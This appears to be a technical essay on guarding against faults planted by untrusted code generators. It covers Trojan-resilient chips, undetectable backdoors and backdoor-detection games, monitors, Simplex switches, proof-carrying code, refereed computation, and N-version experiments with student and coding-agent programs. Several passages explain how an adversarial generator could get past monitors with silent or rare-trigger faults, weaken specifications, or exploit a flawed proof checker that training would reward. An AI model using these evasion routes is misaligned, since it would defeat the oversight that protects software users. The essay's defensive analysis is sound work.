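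Bronchain and colleagues give the 2016 result in this form. In 2020, Dziembowski and colleagues corrected an error in the statement of their main theorem. *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, by Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, later summarized the result as a guarantee for fewer than half as many runs as tests, with a failure probability that falls exponentially as groups are added. The exponential decrease is therefore better supported than the exact constant 4.

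### What the chips cost

Bronchain and colleagues built one group of three chips and a master on a circuit board for 120 dollars. The board encrypted data with AES, the standard encryption method, at a measured 2.4 megabits per second. From this they estimated that faster connections would allow 55 megabits per second per group. A system of 13 groups, which they did not build, would cost 640 dollars, and after seven days of testing it could encrypt one gigabit with a probability of about 2⁻⁸⁹ that any output was wrong.

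Bronchain and colleagues also estimated the size of the master, which determines whether trusting it is realistic. For the 13 groups, the master would take up the area of about 340 simple logic gates, compared with 2,400 for a very compact AES chip. A buyer could inspect a circuit that small more thoroughly, although they leave open whether someone could still hide a useful Trojan in it.

The protection lasts only for the *n* runs chosen in advance. Alternatively, the untrusted chip can supply a short mathematical proof with every answer for the master to verify. This works for any number of runs, but the master is more complicated, and a malicious chip can stop the system by sending bad proofs.

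Cryptographic hardware can also spread trust over several suppliers. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, built a device with 120 chips that protects its secret keys as long as at least one chip in each working group is honest. They calculate the chance of security as 1 − *q*ᵏ, where *q* is the chance that a given supplier's chip is compromised and *k* is the number of suppliers. For *q* = 1% and three suppliers, all three chips are compromised one time in a million. The formula assumes that the suppliers' risks are independent, so it overstates security if the risks share a cause, as with the three model vendors. Testing amplification does not depend on *q*, because it already assumes a malicious manufacturer.

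### Comparing unmodified chips

Chakraborty and colleagues looked for a scheme with less overhead, in which the factory makes the original circuit unchanged and the master only compares outputs. They began with two chips. The tester runs the first a random number of times and leaves the second untested. In use, the master gives both chips the same inputs and stops if their outputs differ. If both chips contain the same time bomb, their counts differ, so they start failing at different times and the master detects the mismatch.

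A cheat code defeats this pair because both chips receive the trigger and can give matching wrong answers from then on. So the master needs a third chip, and tosses a coin for each input to decide whether the second or the third chip checks the first. If a trigger switches the first and second chips to wrong answers, the third remains correct, and the master detects the disagreement the first time the coin toss selects the third chip.

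The full scheme uses twelve copies. Let *T* be the maximum number of tests per chip. The theorem states that for any probability *c*, however small, there is a constant *c*′ such that a manufacturer's chance of both escaping detection and making more than a share *c*′/*T* of the outputs wrong over a long period is less than *c*. In the proof for the two-chip scheme, against Trojans whose only memory is a counter, *c* = 5% gives a *c*′ of about 378,000, so a billion tests would limit the wrong outputs to about 0.04%. They did not try to make the constants small, and they conjecture that two chips are enough if the master checks one against the other at random moments.

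No scheme of this kind can do much better than 1/*T*. The manufacturer can choose a random 1/*T* of all inputs as triggers, and *T* random tests of a chip then miss all of them about 37% of the time. A single chip gives no useful protection, since it can produce correct outputs for *T* runs and wrong ones afterwards.

| Scheme | Who makes the untrusted chips | What the master does | What the scheme guarantees |
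|---|---|---|---|
| Testing amplification | one manufacturer | splits inputs, recombines outputs, votes | right outputs for a limited number of runs, with high probability |
| A proof with every output | one manufacturer | verifies proofs | almost no chance of accepting a wrong output, but a chip can stop the system |
| Twelve unmodified copies | one manufacturer | compares outputs | few wrong outputs in the long run, on independent random inputs |

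The restriction to independent random inputs in the last row is severe, because an opponent who supplies the inputs can send triggers at any time. Even a few wrong outputs can be too many if the chip holds a secret key, since the manufacturer can use them to leak the key.

*Provable countermeasures against Hardware Trojans* (Gałązka, 2024) describes circuits that a buyer can test with a small, fixed set of inputs and then use for any number of runs. These circuits are less than 20 times as large as the originals. The result assumes that the manufacturer can alter parts of the circuit but not its layout, a restriction that would be hard to impose on the author of a program.

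All of these schemes assume that the buyer has a correct design and distrusts only the factory, but a code generator usually writes the design itself. The closest case in software is probably an agent that rewrites a slow, trusted program to make it faster, because the old program can supply the right answers for the tests.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that finding a backdoor can be impossible, so a team that cannot hide the inputs from a program cannot always rely on searching for the backdoor instead. Their simplest construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker changes a machine-learning model so that it checks whether its input contains a valid signature, perhaps hidden in small details, and behaves differently if it does. A defender who can only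 run the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which it misbehaves.

The same trick would work in an ordinary program whose inputs have enough room for a signature. A reviewer who reads the source code might notice, since a function about circles doesn't need to verify signatures. But the 2022 paper also shows that for some kinds of model, a defender with the model's complete description can't tell an altered model from an unaltered one without breaking standard cryptography.

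Goldwasser and colleagues responded in 2024 with methods, based on self-correction, that remove backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to washing one's hands without first checking for germs. In their example, a tax authority buys a model that flags suspicious returns, and the seller charges tax evaders for a small change to how they write their address, which makes the model approve their returns. The authority wants a procedure that wraps the model and gives essentially the same results whether or not the seller planted a backdoor.

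They construct such procedures for cases where the true answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. These assumptions are about the world, and the model may be malicious in any way as long as it is accurate on average. The procedure's results are also only accurate on average, so it may still be wrong about a particular tax return, but the seller can no longer choose which one.

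The checker's queries must be spread over the ordinary data, and the checker must be able to work out the answer for the original input from the answers to those queries. Adding a little random noise to the input and taking the majority answer would not be enough, because an attacker who wants the wrong answer on one input can also corrupt all the inputs close to it, with hardly any effect on overall accuracy. Tax law probably doesn't have the structure needed to meet both requirements.

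### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. It defines a game for any class of yes-or-no functions. The attacker chooses a function *f* from the class and a probability distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker must find another function in the class that differs from *f* on the trigger but disagrees with *f* on at most a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must say which. The defender may read the function's full description and see its answers on random inputs.

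If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. Functions of the form "is the input at least *a*?" have VC dimension 1 because they can give either answer on one input, but none returns yes for 3 and no for 5. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's lowest possible chance of error is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to the one half that guessing would give.

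The defender gets this result by learning from the function's answers on a small random sample. It uses them to predict the answer on the input it received, repeats this with new samples, and takes the majority prediction. If the function's actual answer differs, the defender reports a trigger. The function may already contain a backdoor, but a small random sample will probably miss the few inputs where the backdoor changes the answer. If the class of functions is simple enough, the answers on other inputs largely determine the right answer on the trigger.

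Programs in general are not a simple class, and Christiano and colleagues prove that if certain cryptographic methods are secure, no efficient defender can reliably win the game for all circuits of practical size. Roughly, the attacker uses a function whose answers look random, so the defender can't infer the right answer on the trigger from answers on other inputs. The attacker then scrambles the code with indistinguishability obfuscation, so reading it doesn't help either. Efficient defence is possible for every class that is efficiently learnable, and for some others. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs, detection takes no longer than evaluating a single tree.

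In the game, the trigger is chosen at random, which makes the defender's task easier than it would be in practice. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the altered function and the original could swap roles, and no defender could tell them apart. Someone who plants a fault in a program normally chooses the trigger. The impossibility result still applies to such an opponent, who has more freedom than the attacker in the game, but the successful defences may not. Goldwasser and colleagues assume the opposite, that the attacker chooses the trigger and the data come from nature.

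The impossibility result is about the hardest programs in the class. A team can rule out the scrambled programs in the proof by refusing code that its reviewers can't understand. It can't apply that rule to the language model that wrote the code, since nobody can understand a large neural network by reading it.

### Which software has the right structure

Self-correction suits computations with an algebraic structure, such as modular arithmetic, matrix products, polynomials and Fourier transforms, which make up much of cryptography, signal processing and scientific computing. Many other tasks are easier to check than to carry out. For example, a checker can test a solution to a system of linear equations by substituting it into the equations, without random numbers.

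When checking a sorted list of payments, for example, the checker can easily confirm that the list is in order, but a malicious program might have dropped one payment and duplicated another. To detect this, the checker draws a random number *r* modulo a large prime *p*. For each of the original and sorted lists, it subtracts every item from *r* and multiplies the differences together modulo *p*. The items must be numbers below *p*. If the two lists contain the same items, the products are equal. If they don't, the products match with probability at most *k*/*p* for *k* items, by the same argument about polynomials as for the keyed checksum. For a million payments and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, this bound is again about 4 in 10 trillion.

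Some yes-or-no functions can return evidence with their answers. In the circle example, a version that answers yes can also return a centre, and the checker tests whether all three points lie within 6 of it. For the points (0, 0), (5, 1) and (10, 0), the centre (5, 0) proves the answer is yes. A version that answers no would have to return two points more than 12 apart, or a triangle without an obtuse angle whose circumcircle has a radius above 6. The faulty version A could do neither, so the checker would reject its answer. For three points, the checker is nearly as long as the function itself, but the same kind of evidence works for a million points, where finding the circle is harder than checking it.

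Much ordinary software has none of this structure. For example, if a function decides whether a user may open a file, a checker can't split the user's name into two random names and combine the answers. If the rules are a long list of special cases, the checker can also infer little about one user from the answers for others. In principle, a team could rewrite the function as a three-party computation on random shares, but it would need a correct version to start from.

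## Monitors, fallbacks and small trusted parts

Most software lacks the structure that self-correction needs, so teams usually protect it with a second, simpler program that checks the first or takes over from it. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, call such designs asymmetric because one part does the work and the other only protects it, whereas the versions in a vote all do the same job. Examples range from a single test inside a function to a watchdog program that monitors a whole system. Popov and Strigini observe that engineers accept monitors as obviously good practice while N-version programming remains controversial, and they argue that monitors deserve the same scrutiny.

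How much a monitor or fallback helps against an opponent depends on the evidence behind it. That evidence is usually a measured detection rate, which an opponent can make meaningless. For some designs, it is instead an argument that covers anything the untrusted program could do, so only a few small parts have to be correct.

### Measuring coverage with planted faults

A monitor's coverage is the share of faults, from a stated distribution, that it detects. In *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Dugan and Trivedi (1989) use the word for the probability that a whole system recovers when a fault occurs. Small gaps in coverage can cause more system failures than a shortage of spare parts. Suppose two processors each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, and the system survives the loss of one if a monitor notices and switches to the other. The chance that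 both fail is 1 in 10,000. If the monitor misses 1% of failures, missed single failures add another 2 in 10,000 to the system's chance of failing. If it misses 10%, they add 20 in 10,000.

Natural failures are usually too rare for measuring coverage, so engineers use *fault injection*. They deliberately put defects into a working system, run it, and count how many the monitor catches. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe how to combine such counts with a model of how faults occur in practice.

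The result depends on which faults the engineers inject. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared three ways of injecting faults into OpenStack, a program for running cloud data centres. One injector, ProFIPy, applies hand-written rules such as leaving out a function call. The other two are language models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, both trained further on about 5,000 real bugs from Python projects. After injecting each fault, the researchers started a virtual machine, attached a storage volume, wrote data to it, read the data back and deleted everything.

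Some faults crashed a service or produced an error message. Others were silent, meaning OpenStack reported success but had created something unusable. A simple monitor that raises an alarm whenever a service crashes or reports an error would miss only the silent failures. We can calculate its coverage from the counts for Nova, the part of OpenStack that manages virtual machines.

| Injector | Faults injected | Failures | Silent failures | Coverage of the simple monitor |
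|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFIPy | 23 | 16 | 7 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 22 | 15 | 4 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 21 | 13 | 2 | 85% |

The samples are small, so chance may explain part of the difference. The choice of functions doesn't seem to explain it, because the silent failures again numbered 7, 4 and 2 on the 20 Nova functions that all three injectors changed.

An opponent who knew about this monitor would plant only silent faults, and the monitor catches none of those. A fault with a rare trigger would be left out of the coverage calculation, because the test would end without a failure. Nothing visibly failed in 22 of the 66 Nova tests, and in 16 of those the changed code had run. De Rosa and colleagues could not tell whether OpenStack had absorbed these faults, whether the changes were harmless, or whether their test didn't bring out the effect.

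### One in ten thousand

Suppose a coding agent writes the program that drives a delivery van. A monitor inspects the program's commands and misses 1% of dangerous faults. The fallback is an emergency brake with its own radar, and 1% of dangerous faults get past it too. The usual calculation multiplies the two rates, so that one dangerous fault in 10,000 is expected to get past both.

This arithmetic applies only because the brake works without an alarm from the monitor. If the brake needed one, a failure of either part would be enough to cause a crash, and about 2% of dangerous faults would get through.

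Multiplying the rates also assumes that the monitor and the brake miss faults independently. Suppose one fault in ten is subtle, and each layer misses 10% of the subtle faults and none of the others. Each layer still misses 1% of all faults. Both miss one fault in 1,000 if they miss subtle faults independently of each other, and one in 100 if they miss exactly the same ones. Popov and Strigini apply Eckhardt and Lee's model to monitors and find the same problem as with voted versions. A monitor may often make different mistakes from the program it watches, as many engineers expect, because it is simpler and has a different specification. But people once thought it equally reasonable to expect separately developed versions to fail independently.

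The calculation also assumes that faults in use come from the same distribution as the injected ones. A monitor receives both the input and the program's output, so the cases it has to check depend on the program. If a team switches to a new code generator, users may send the same inputs as before, but the monitor will receive different wrong outputs. Coverage measured with the old generator's faults may then be wrong, even if nobody is malicious.

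Designers sometimes leave a gap in a checker on purpose. Popov and Strigini give the example of a program that must calculate sin *x* to within 5%, for *x* between 0 and 2. Its checker quickly tests that the output does not exceed 1 and does not exceed *x* by more than a small margin. A program that always returns half the right value passes both tests, even if the checker's code is perfect. They call such a checker a *partial checker*. A *complete checker* catches every wrong output and raises no false alarms, for example by applying the inverse function and comparing the result with the original input.

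Protection against an opponent depends on whether any fault gets past both layers. Suppose there are 10,000 possible faults and each layer misses 100 of them, with one missed fault in common. A randomly drawn fault gets past both layers one time in 10,000, the same rate we get by multiplying the two 1% miss rates. An opponent who knows which faults each layer misses picks the common one and succeeds every time. If the layers had no missed fault in common, the opponent could never get past both. An experiment that injected 500 of the 10,000 faults at random usually wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because it would include the common fault only 5% of the time.

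### The effort of finding a way through

The opponent still has to find a fault that both layers miss, and a second layer can make the search harder. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, calculate the effect for a motor whose sensor readings travel to the controller over three encrypted channels, followed by a vote. To forge the result, an attacker must find the keys of two channels. If the channels share one key, an attacker who can try 20% of the possible keys has a 20% chance of success. If each channel has its own key, the chance falls to about 2%, because the attacker must find one key and then find another with the effort that remains.

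The advantage shrinks as the attacker gets stronger. An attacker who can make enough attempts to try every key for one channel finds two separate keys half the time, and with twice as many attempts always finds both. An attacker who can run copies of the monitor and the fallback, and repeatedly test candidate faults against them, is probably closer to this case. The calculation also assumes that finding one key doesn't help with finding the next, but a fault that gets past one monitor may well be a good starting point for getting past another.

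An added part can also create a new weakness. Suppose five encryption products are on the market, and an attacker knows of a fatal flaw in one of them. If the designers use one randomly chosen product for all three channels, the attacker has a 20% chance of being able to both read and forge messages. If they use three different products, forging becomes impossible, but the chance that at least one channel leaks rises to 60%. By this calculation, using different products is worthwhile if a forged message does more than twice as much harm as a leaked one. The same trade-off applies to a monitor that reads everything a program handles, because the monitor could leak it.

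### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the *Simplex architecture*, in which a system switches between a complex controller that performs well and a simple one that engineers can verify. Its safety argument does not depend on which faults the complex controller has. Crenshaw (2008) describes the architecture as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. According to Foo's slides about the paper, which share its title, Sha found that diversity can raise or lower reliability, and that a simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions going matters more.

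In the van, an untrusted controller issues a new command every tenth of a second, and the fallback only brakes. A trusted switch between the controller and the motor passes on a command only if the fallback could still stop the van in time afterwards.

Suppose the van is travelling towards a wall at 10 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 2. The worst command is full acceleration. In a tenth of a second, the van would cover 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 metres per second, and then need about 10.41 metres to stop. So the switch passes the command on if the wall is at least 11.42 metres away, and otherwise lets the fallback take over. It repeats this calculation for the current speed every tenth of a second.

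This rule prevents a collision whatever the controller does. The van starts in a state from which the fallback can stop it before the wall. If the switch passes a command on, the van will still be in such a state a tenth of a second later, because the calculation allowed for the worst command. If the switch blocks the command, the fallback takes over from a state it can handle. The same reasoning applies at every later check. It depends on the van's speed, its distance from the wall and the limits of its brakes and motor, but not on the controller's code, so it holds even if an opponent wrote the controller.

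The opponent can still do anything the rule allows. For example, the van could deliver every parcel to the wrong address, or approach walls so often that the fallback keeps stopping it and it hardly gets anywhere.

The safety claim also fails if the engineers' model of the van is wrong. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 metres per second squared, the van needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. The switch may hand over with only 11.4 metres left, and the van would then hit the wall at about 3 metres per second. An opponent who can choose when the van drives, or falsify its speed sensor, can exploit such a mistake.

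A switch that checks late is worse. Suppose it approves a command when the van is 11.5 metres from the wall, then does not check again for half a second. If the controller accelerates throughout, the van will be 6.25 metres from the wall and moving at 11 metres per second, and it will need 12.1 metres to stop. The controller could cause this delay itself by keeping a processor it shares with the switch busy. The switch therefore needs its own processor, or a guaranteed share of time that the controller cannot take away.

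The guarantee offers little protection if one code generator writes the controller, the fallback and the switch. An opponent who controls that generator could make the switch approve every command at one particular speed. But the switching rule is only a line of arithmetic, so people can write it themselves and check it closely, as a chip buyer can inspect a small trusted master circuit.

Sorting software can use the same architecture. An untrusted program sorts a copy of a list, and a trusted checker checks that the result is in order and contains the same items as the original. If the result is wrong or the program misses its time limit, a slow but very simple verified bubble sort sorts the original. The final list is correct whatever the untrusted program does, as long as that program cannot alter the original list or the checker. The whole process takes at most the time limit plus the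 time the checker and the bubble sort need.

### Proofs that come with the code

In *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in 1997, a program's supplier also provides a formal proof that the program obeys a stated safety rule. The recipient runs the program only if a small trusted checker accepts the proof. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is routine because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

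Suppose a program may read only the entries of a certain array, numbered 0 to *n* − 1. To add them up, the program sets a counter *i* to 0 and, as long as *i* is less than *n*, reads entry *i* and increases *i* by one. From the program's text, a trusted tool generates the statement to be proved, which is that *i* is at least 0 and less than *n* whenever the program reads entry *i*. The proof is short because the counter starts at 0 and only increases, and the program tests that it is less than *n* before every read.

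Suppose the author plants a fault by letting the loop continue while *i* is less than or equal to *n*. The tool then requires a proof that *i* is less than *n* whenever it is less than or equal to *n*. This is false when *i* equals *n*, so no proof exists. The author also can't prove one program and deliver another, because the tool derives the statement to be proved from the program the recipient received.

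A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an invalid proof. With a sound checker, the guarantee covers every input, including triggers that testing would almost certainly miss. For example, no valid proof can show that a circle function with the 64-bit trigger meets a correct specification. The guarantee also doesn't depend on who wrote the program and the proof, so a team can ask an untrusted language model for any number of attempts and keep the first one that the checker accepts.

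The specification is then an obvious target for the opponent. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The array rule above doesn't require the sum to be right. If a code generator also writes the specification, it can define the circle test in terms of the circumcircle, and the faulty circle function will then have a valid proof. A specification that describes only the output also allows a program to send a copy of its input to someone else.

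The software and hardware around the program can also break the guarantee. A proof about source code assumes that the compiler translates it faithfully, and a proof about a function assumes that the libraries it calls behave as described. A proof based on exact arithmetic would also treat Ron and colleagues' two readings of the angle condition as the same, although programs that follow them can give different results.

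Finally, the checker may have a fault that makes it accept one kind of invalid step. People writing honest proofs might never notice, since they have no reason to use such a step. But if developers train a code generator on whether the checker accepts its proofs, the training rewards an accepted invalid proof as much as a valid one. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a single fault that allows a proof of a contradiction could allow a proof of any statement about any program. This is a good reason to keep the checker small and to have different people write a second one.

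### Settling a dispute one step at a time

A proof about a program doesn't show that a remote computer ran it correctly. In *refereed computation*, a client sends the same program to several providers, and if their answers differ, a referee with little computing power works out which are wrong. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) showed that the client can always determine the right answer if at least one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest.

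Suppose two providers run a program for 2⁴⁰ steps, about 1.1 trillion, and report different results. They started in the same state, so they must have diverged at some step. The referee asks each for a fingerprint of the program's whole state, including its memory, at the halfway point. If the fingerprints differ, the providers diverged in the first half, and otherwise in the second. Each round halves the range, so after 40 rounds only one step is left. The providers agree on the state before this step but not after it, so the referee runs the step to find out who is wrong.

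To check the step, the referee needs only the few memory cells that the step uses. The providers compute each fingerprint as a tree of hashes, so they can reveal those cells and show that they belong to the agreed state. The method assumes that nobody can find two different states with the same fingerprint. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype, Quin, that handles Windows programs.

An opponent who can't win a dispute may still be able to prolong it. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024), in *BoLD*, study this problem for Arbitrum, which processes transactions outside a main blockchain such as Ethereum and posts the results there. A program on the main blockchain referees disputes about them. In Arbitrum's original protocol, each participant could be in only one dispute at a time. An attacker with ten participants could have one defend a false result while the other nine posed as challengers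 and lost as slowly as possible, delaying the outcome by about 20 challenge periods. Each period must last at least about a week, because the attacker may be able to keep honest messages off the blockchain for that long.

BoLD requires each participant to commit to the whole sequence of states, not just the last one. Every stage of a dispute then has only one correct response, which any honest participant can supply. In its simplest form, the protocol ends within two challenge periods, however many false results the attacker posts. Computing a fingerprint of the state after every step would be too slow for a run of 2⁵⁵ steps, so participants can compute one every 2²⁵ steps and add more only within the disputed interval.

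*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted refereed computation to training and running neural networks. The referee first finds the training step at which two providers diverged and then the single operation within it, such as a matrix product. If the providers save 20 checkpoints at each level of detail, they repeat less than 6% of the training to settle a dispute. The referee uses about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

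Honest providers must get identical results down to the last bit, or the referee may wrongly blame one of them for a rounding difference. Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, and on a computer (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that makes every processor use the same order. It adds about 60% to the running time of a language model with a billion parameters. They put the total computation, including the second provider's, at less than ten times that of running the program once. A cryptographic proof of correct execution takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the program itself.

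The guarantee no longer holds if every provider is dishonest. If their answers conflict, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining wrong one. If they all give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute for the referee to settle.

Refereed computation also checks only that the providers ran the agreed program, not that the program is good. If a code generator put a backdoor in the program, an honest provider will run it with the backdoor and win any dispute about the result. The same limit applies to training a code generator. Refereed computation can expose a provider who secretly adds poisoned examples to the agreed data, but if the agreed data already contains them, every honest provider will produce the same backdoored model.

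### Variants that one attack cannot fool together

Running different builds of one program side by side can reveal some attacks. In 2006, security researchers proposed *N-variant systems*, in which an automatic tool makes two or more variants of a program. A trusted component gives every input to all the variants, and a monitor compares what they do. The variants differ in one specific way, chosen so that a certain kind of attack can't succeed on all of them without raising an alarm, whereas the versions in N-version programming differ in whatever ways their programmers happened to choose.

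In one design, the first variant uses only memory addresses that begin with a 0 bit, and the second uses only addresses that begin with a 1. Many attacks that exploit memory errors write to a particular address. Any address the attacker chooses is invalid in one of the variants. The operating system stops that variant when it tries to use the address, and the monitor then stops the other before it can send anything out.

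A common alternative is to place a program's data at random addresses, which protects the data only while the attacker doesn't know those addresses. The two-variant design needs no secret, because even an attacker who knows both memory layouts can't write an address that begins with both 0 and 1.

Another design puts a tag in front of every machine instruction, with a different tag in each variant. The system checks and removes the tags just before the instructions run. An attacker who sends the same instructions to both variants can give each instruction at most one of the two tags, so at least one variant rejects it.

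The guarantee holds only if the variants behave identically on ordinary inputs and every attack of the chosen kind causes an alarm in at least one variant. The researchers state both conditions precisely but do not fully prove them for real server software. Some memory attacks fall outside the guarantee. An attacker who overwrites only the last part of an existing address leaves its first bit intact, so the altered address may be valid in both variants. The monitor stops the service when it detects an attack, so an attacker can still cause an outage.

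The overhead depends on how closely the monitor follows the variants. In a first prototype, with the variants on separate machines, the average response time of a web server rose from 0.2 to 2.9 milliseconds. Differences between the machines also caused false alarms, for example when a page included the time. The researchers then moved the monitor into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. There it compares the variants' requests to the system, carries out each input operation once and gives both variants the same data.

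N-variant systems protect an honestly written program from outside attackers. A malicious author can put a backdoor in the source code instead of corrupting memory. The tool that builds the variants copies the backdoor into each one, so they all give the same wrong answer. The author could also weaken the protection against outsiders by making the program test the first bit of one of its own addresses. The variants could then drift into different states without visibly disagreeing, until an input can take over one while the other handles it normally. The protection relies on the assumption that sensible programs do not make decisions based on their own memory addresses. A team using an untrusted code generator would have to check the generated code for such decisions.

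## Experiments on accidental faults in separately written programs

Unlike an N-variant system, N-version programming depends on programmers making different mistakes when they work separately. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested this by having many people write the same program and counting how often the programs fail on the same input. More recently, they have done the same with many language models. Nobody planted faults in these experiments, so the results describe ordinary mistakes.

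### Twenty-seven student programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, each write the Launch Interceptor Program in Pascal from the same specification. The students agreed not to discuss the program with each other. They had fifteen worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different 200 because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

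The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values was wrong. The programs were reliable even by this strict standard. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 702 of the million inputs.

To test whether the 27 programs failed independently, Knight and Leveson calculated how often at least two would fail on the same input if they did. If program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the probability that none fails on an input is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇). The probability that at least two fail is 1 minus this product, minus the probability that exactly one fails. With the measured failure rates, the expected count was about 126 inputs in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11. The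 actual count was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all affected programs from both universities, so they probably didn't arise because students at one university had learned the same wrong idea from the same teacher. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would have been expected to fail together on about 0.3 inputs.

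About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program, but the same mistake didn't always make programs fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is harmless in exact arithmetic, but not with the limited-precision comparison that the specification required. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one program fail this way. Two other programs, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, overlooked the case where the points form an angle of 180 degrees. One failed on 231 inputs and the other on 37 of those.

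The published counts also show how much voting would have helped. If four of the 27 programs fail on an input, for example, 142 of the 2,925 possible triples contain at least two of those four. Adding up such counts over all inputs shows that the average triple fails on about 37 inputs in a million. That is a nineteenth of the average for single programs, but if the programs had failed independently, the expected rate would have been about one in a million. The average group of five fails on about 10 inputs in a million. Any vote among 17 or more programs would have been right every time, since no more than eight ever failed together. But an unlucky team could have ended up with versions 3, 8 and 20, which would have failed as a triple on at least 325 inputs, slightly more than version 8 alone.

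Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts more joint failures than independence would whenever some inputs are harder than others, even if the programmers never communicate. On average, two of the student programs failed together on 13 inputs in a million, compared with 0.4 expected under independence, so under the model nearly all joint failures come from the variation in difficulty.

### The dispute

Knight and Leveson concluded only that the versions of this program did not fail independently, and that reliability calculations that assume independence may be too optimistic. Algirdas Avižienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the experiment in a series of papers. They argued that the students who wrote the versions had worked without proper development standards, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the program was too small to allow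 much diversity, and that their own experiments had produced different results.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered these points one by one. The critics' main evidence was an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, with six versions of a flight-control program. Its developers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them. But a vote depends on whether failures coincide, and nobody had published an analysis of coincident failures for the six versions. Many of the common failures in the student programs came from mistakes that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. Testing after acceptance found five more faults in the Los Angeles programs, and two of them were identical. That is a small number, but it suggests that common faults may be more likely to survive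 testing.

The argument about size was also weaker than it looked. The Los Angeles specification was 64 pages long and the students' was six, but the longer one prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers fewer ways to write different programs.

One critic also objected to the definition of failure, arguing that a voted system gives a wrong result only if the wrong versions agree, so a majority that fails in different ways should not count as a system failure. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has also failed. This is reasonable for a missile-defence program, but giving no answer may be acceptable in a system that can safely stop. Knight and Leveson also repeated the vote separately for each output value, as a critic had suggested, and got the same results.

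The best evidence on the dispute came from a larger NASA-led experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which four universities produced 20 versions of one program. David Eckhardt, of the Eckhardt–Lee model, led the analysis, and one of the critics took part in it. According to Knight and Leveson, the group also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. Voting again reduced failures substantially, from 0.6% of inputs for the average version to 0.02% for the average group of three.

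The two sides disagreed most about aircraft and other systems that must fail no more than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level. Suppose two versions each fail on one input in 100,000. If their failures are independent, they fail together on one input in 10 billion. Even if they fail together a thousand times as often, on one input in 10 million, a million tests would show no joint failure about 90% of the time. A million tests were enough to refute independence for the student programs because those programs failed together so often.

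### Forty-eight programs from coding agents

Coding agents made it cheap to repeat the experiment, which few organisations could afford to do with 27 new programmers. Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, drawn from five agent systems and 23 models. Twelve combinations produced no usable program, five produced one that crashed immediately, and four produced one that gave wrong answers on the 200 acceptance tests. The programs from the other 48 were then tested on the million inputs.

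Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The difference is 29 standard deviations, again far too large to be chance.

| Over a million inputs | 27 student programs | 48 agent programs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the average program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
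| The same under independence | 126 | 115 |
| Joint failures of the average pair | 13 | 57 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | 18 |
| Failures of the average voted triple | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs were individually more reliable, but they failed together more often, so voting reduced failures by a factor of three instead of 19. The two experiments drew their inputs differently, so this comparison is rough.

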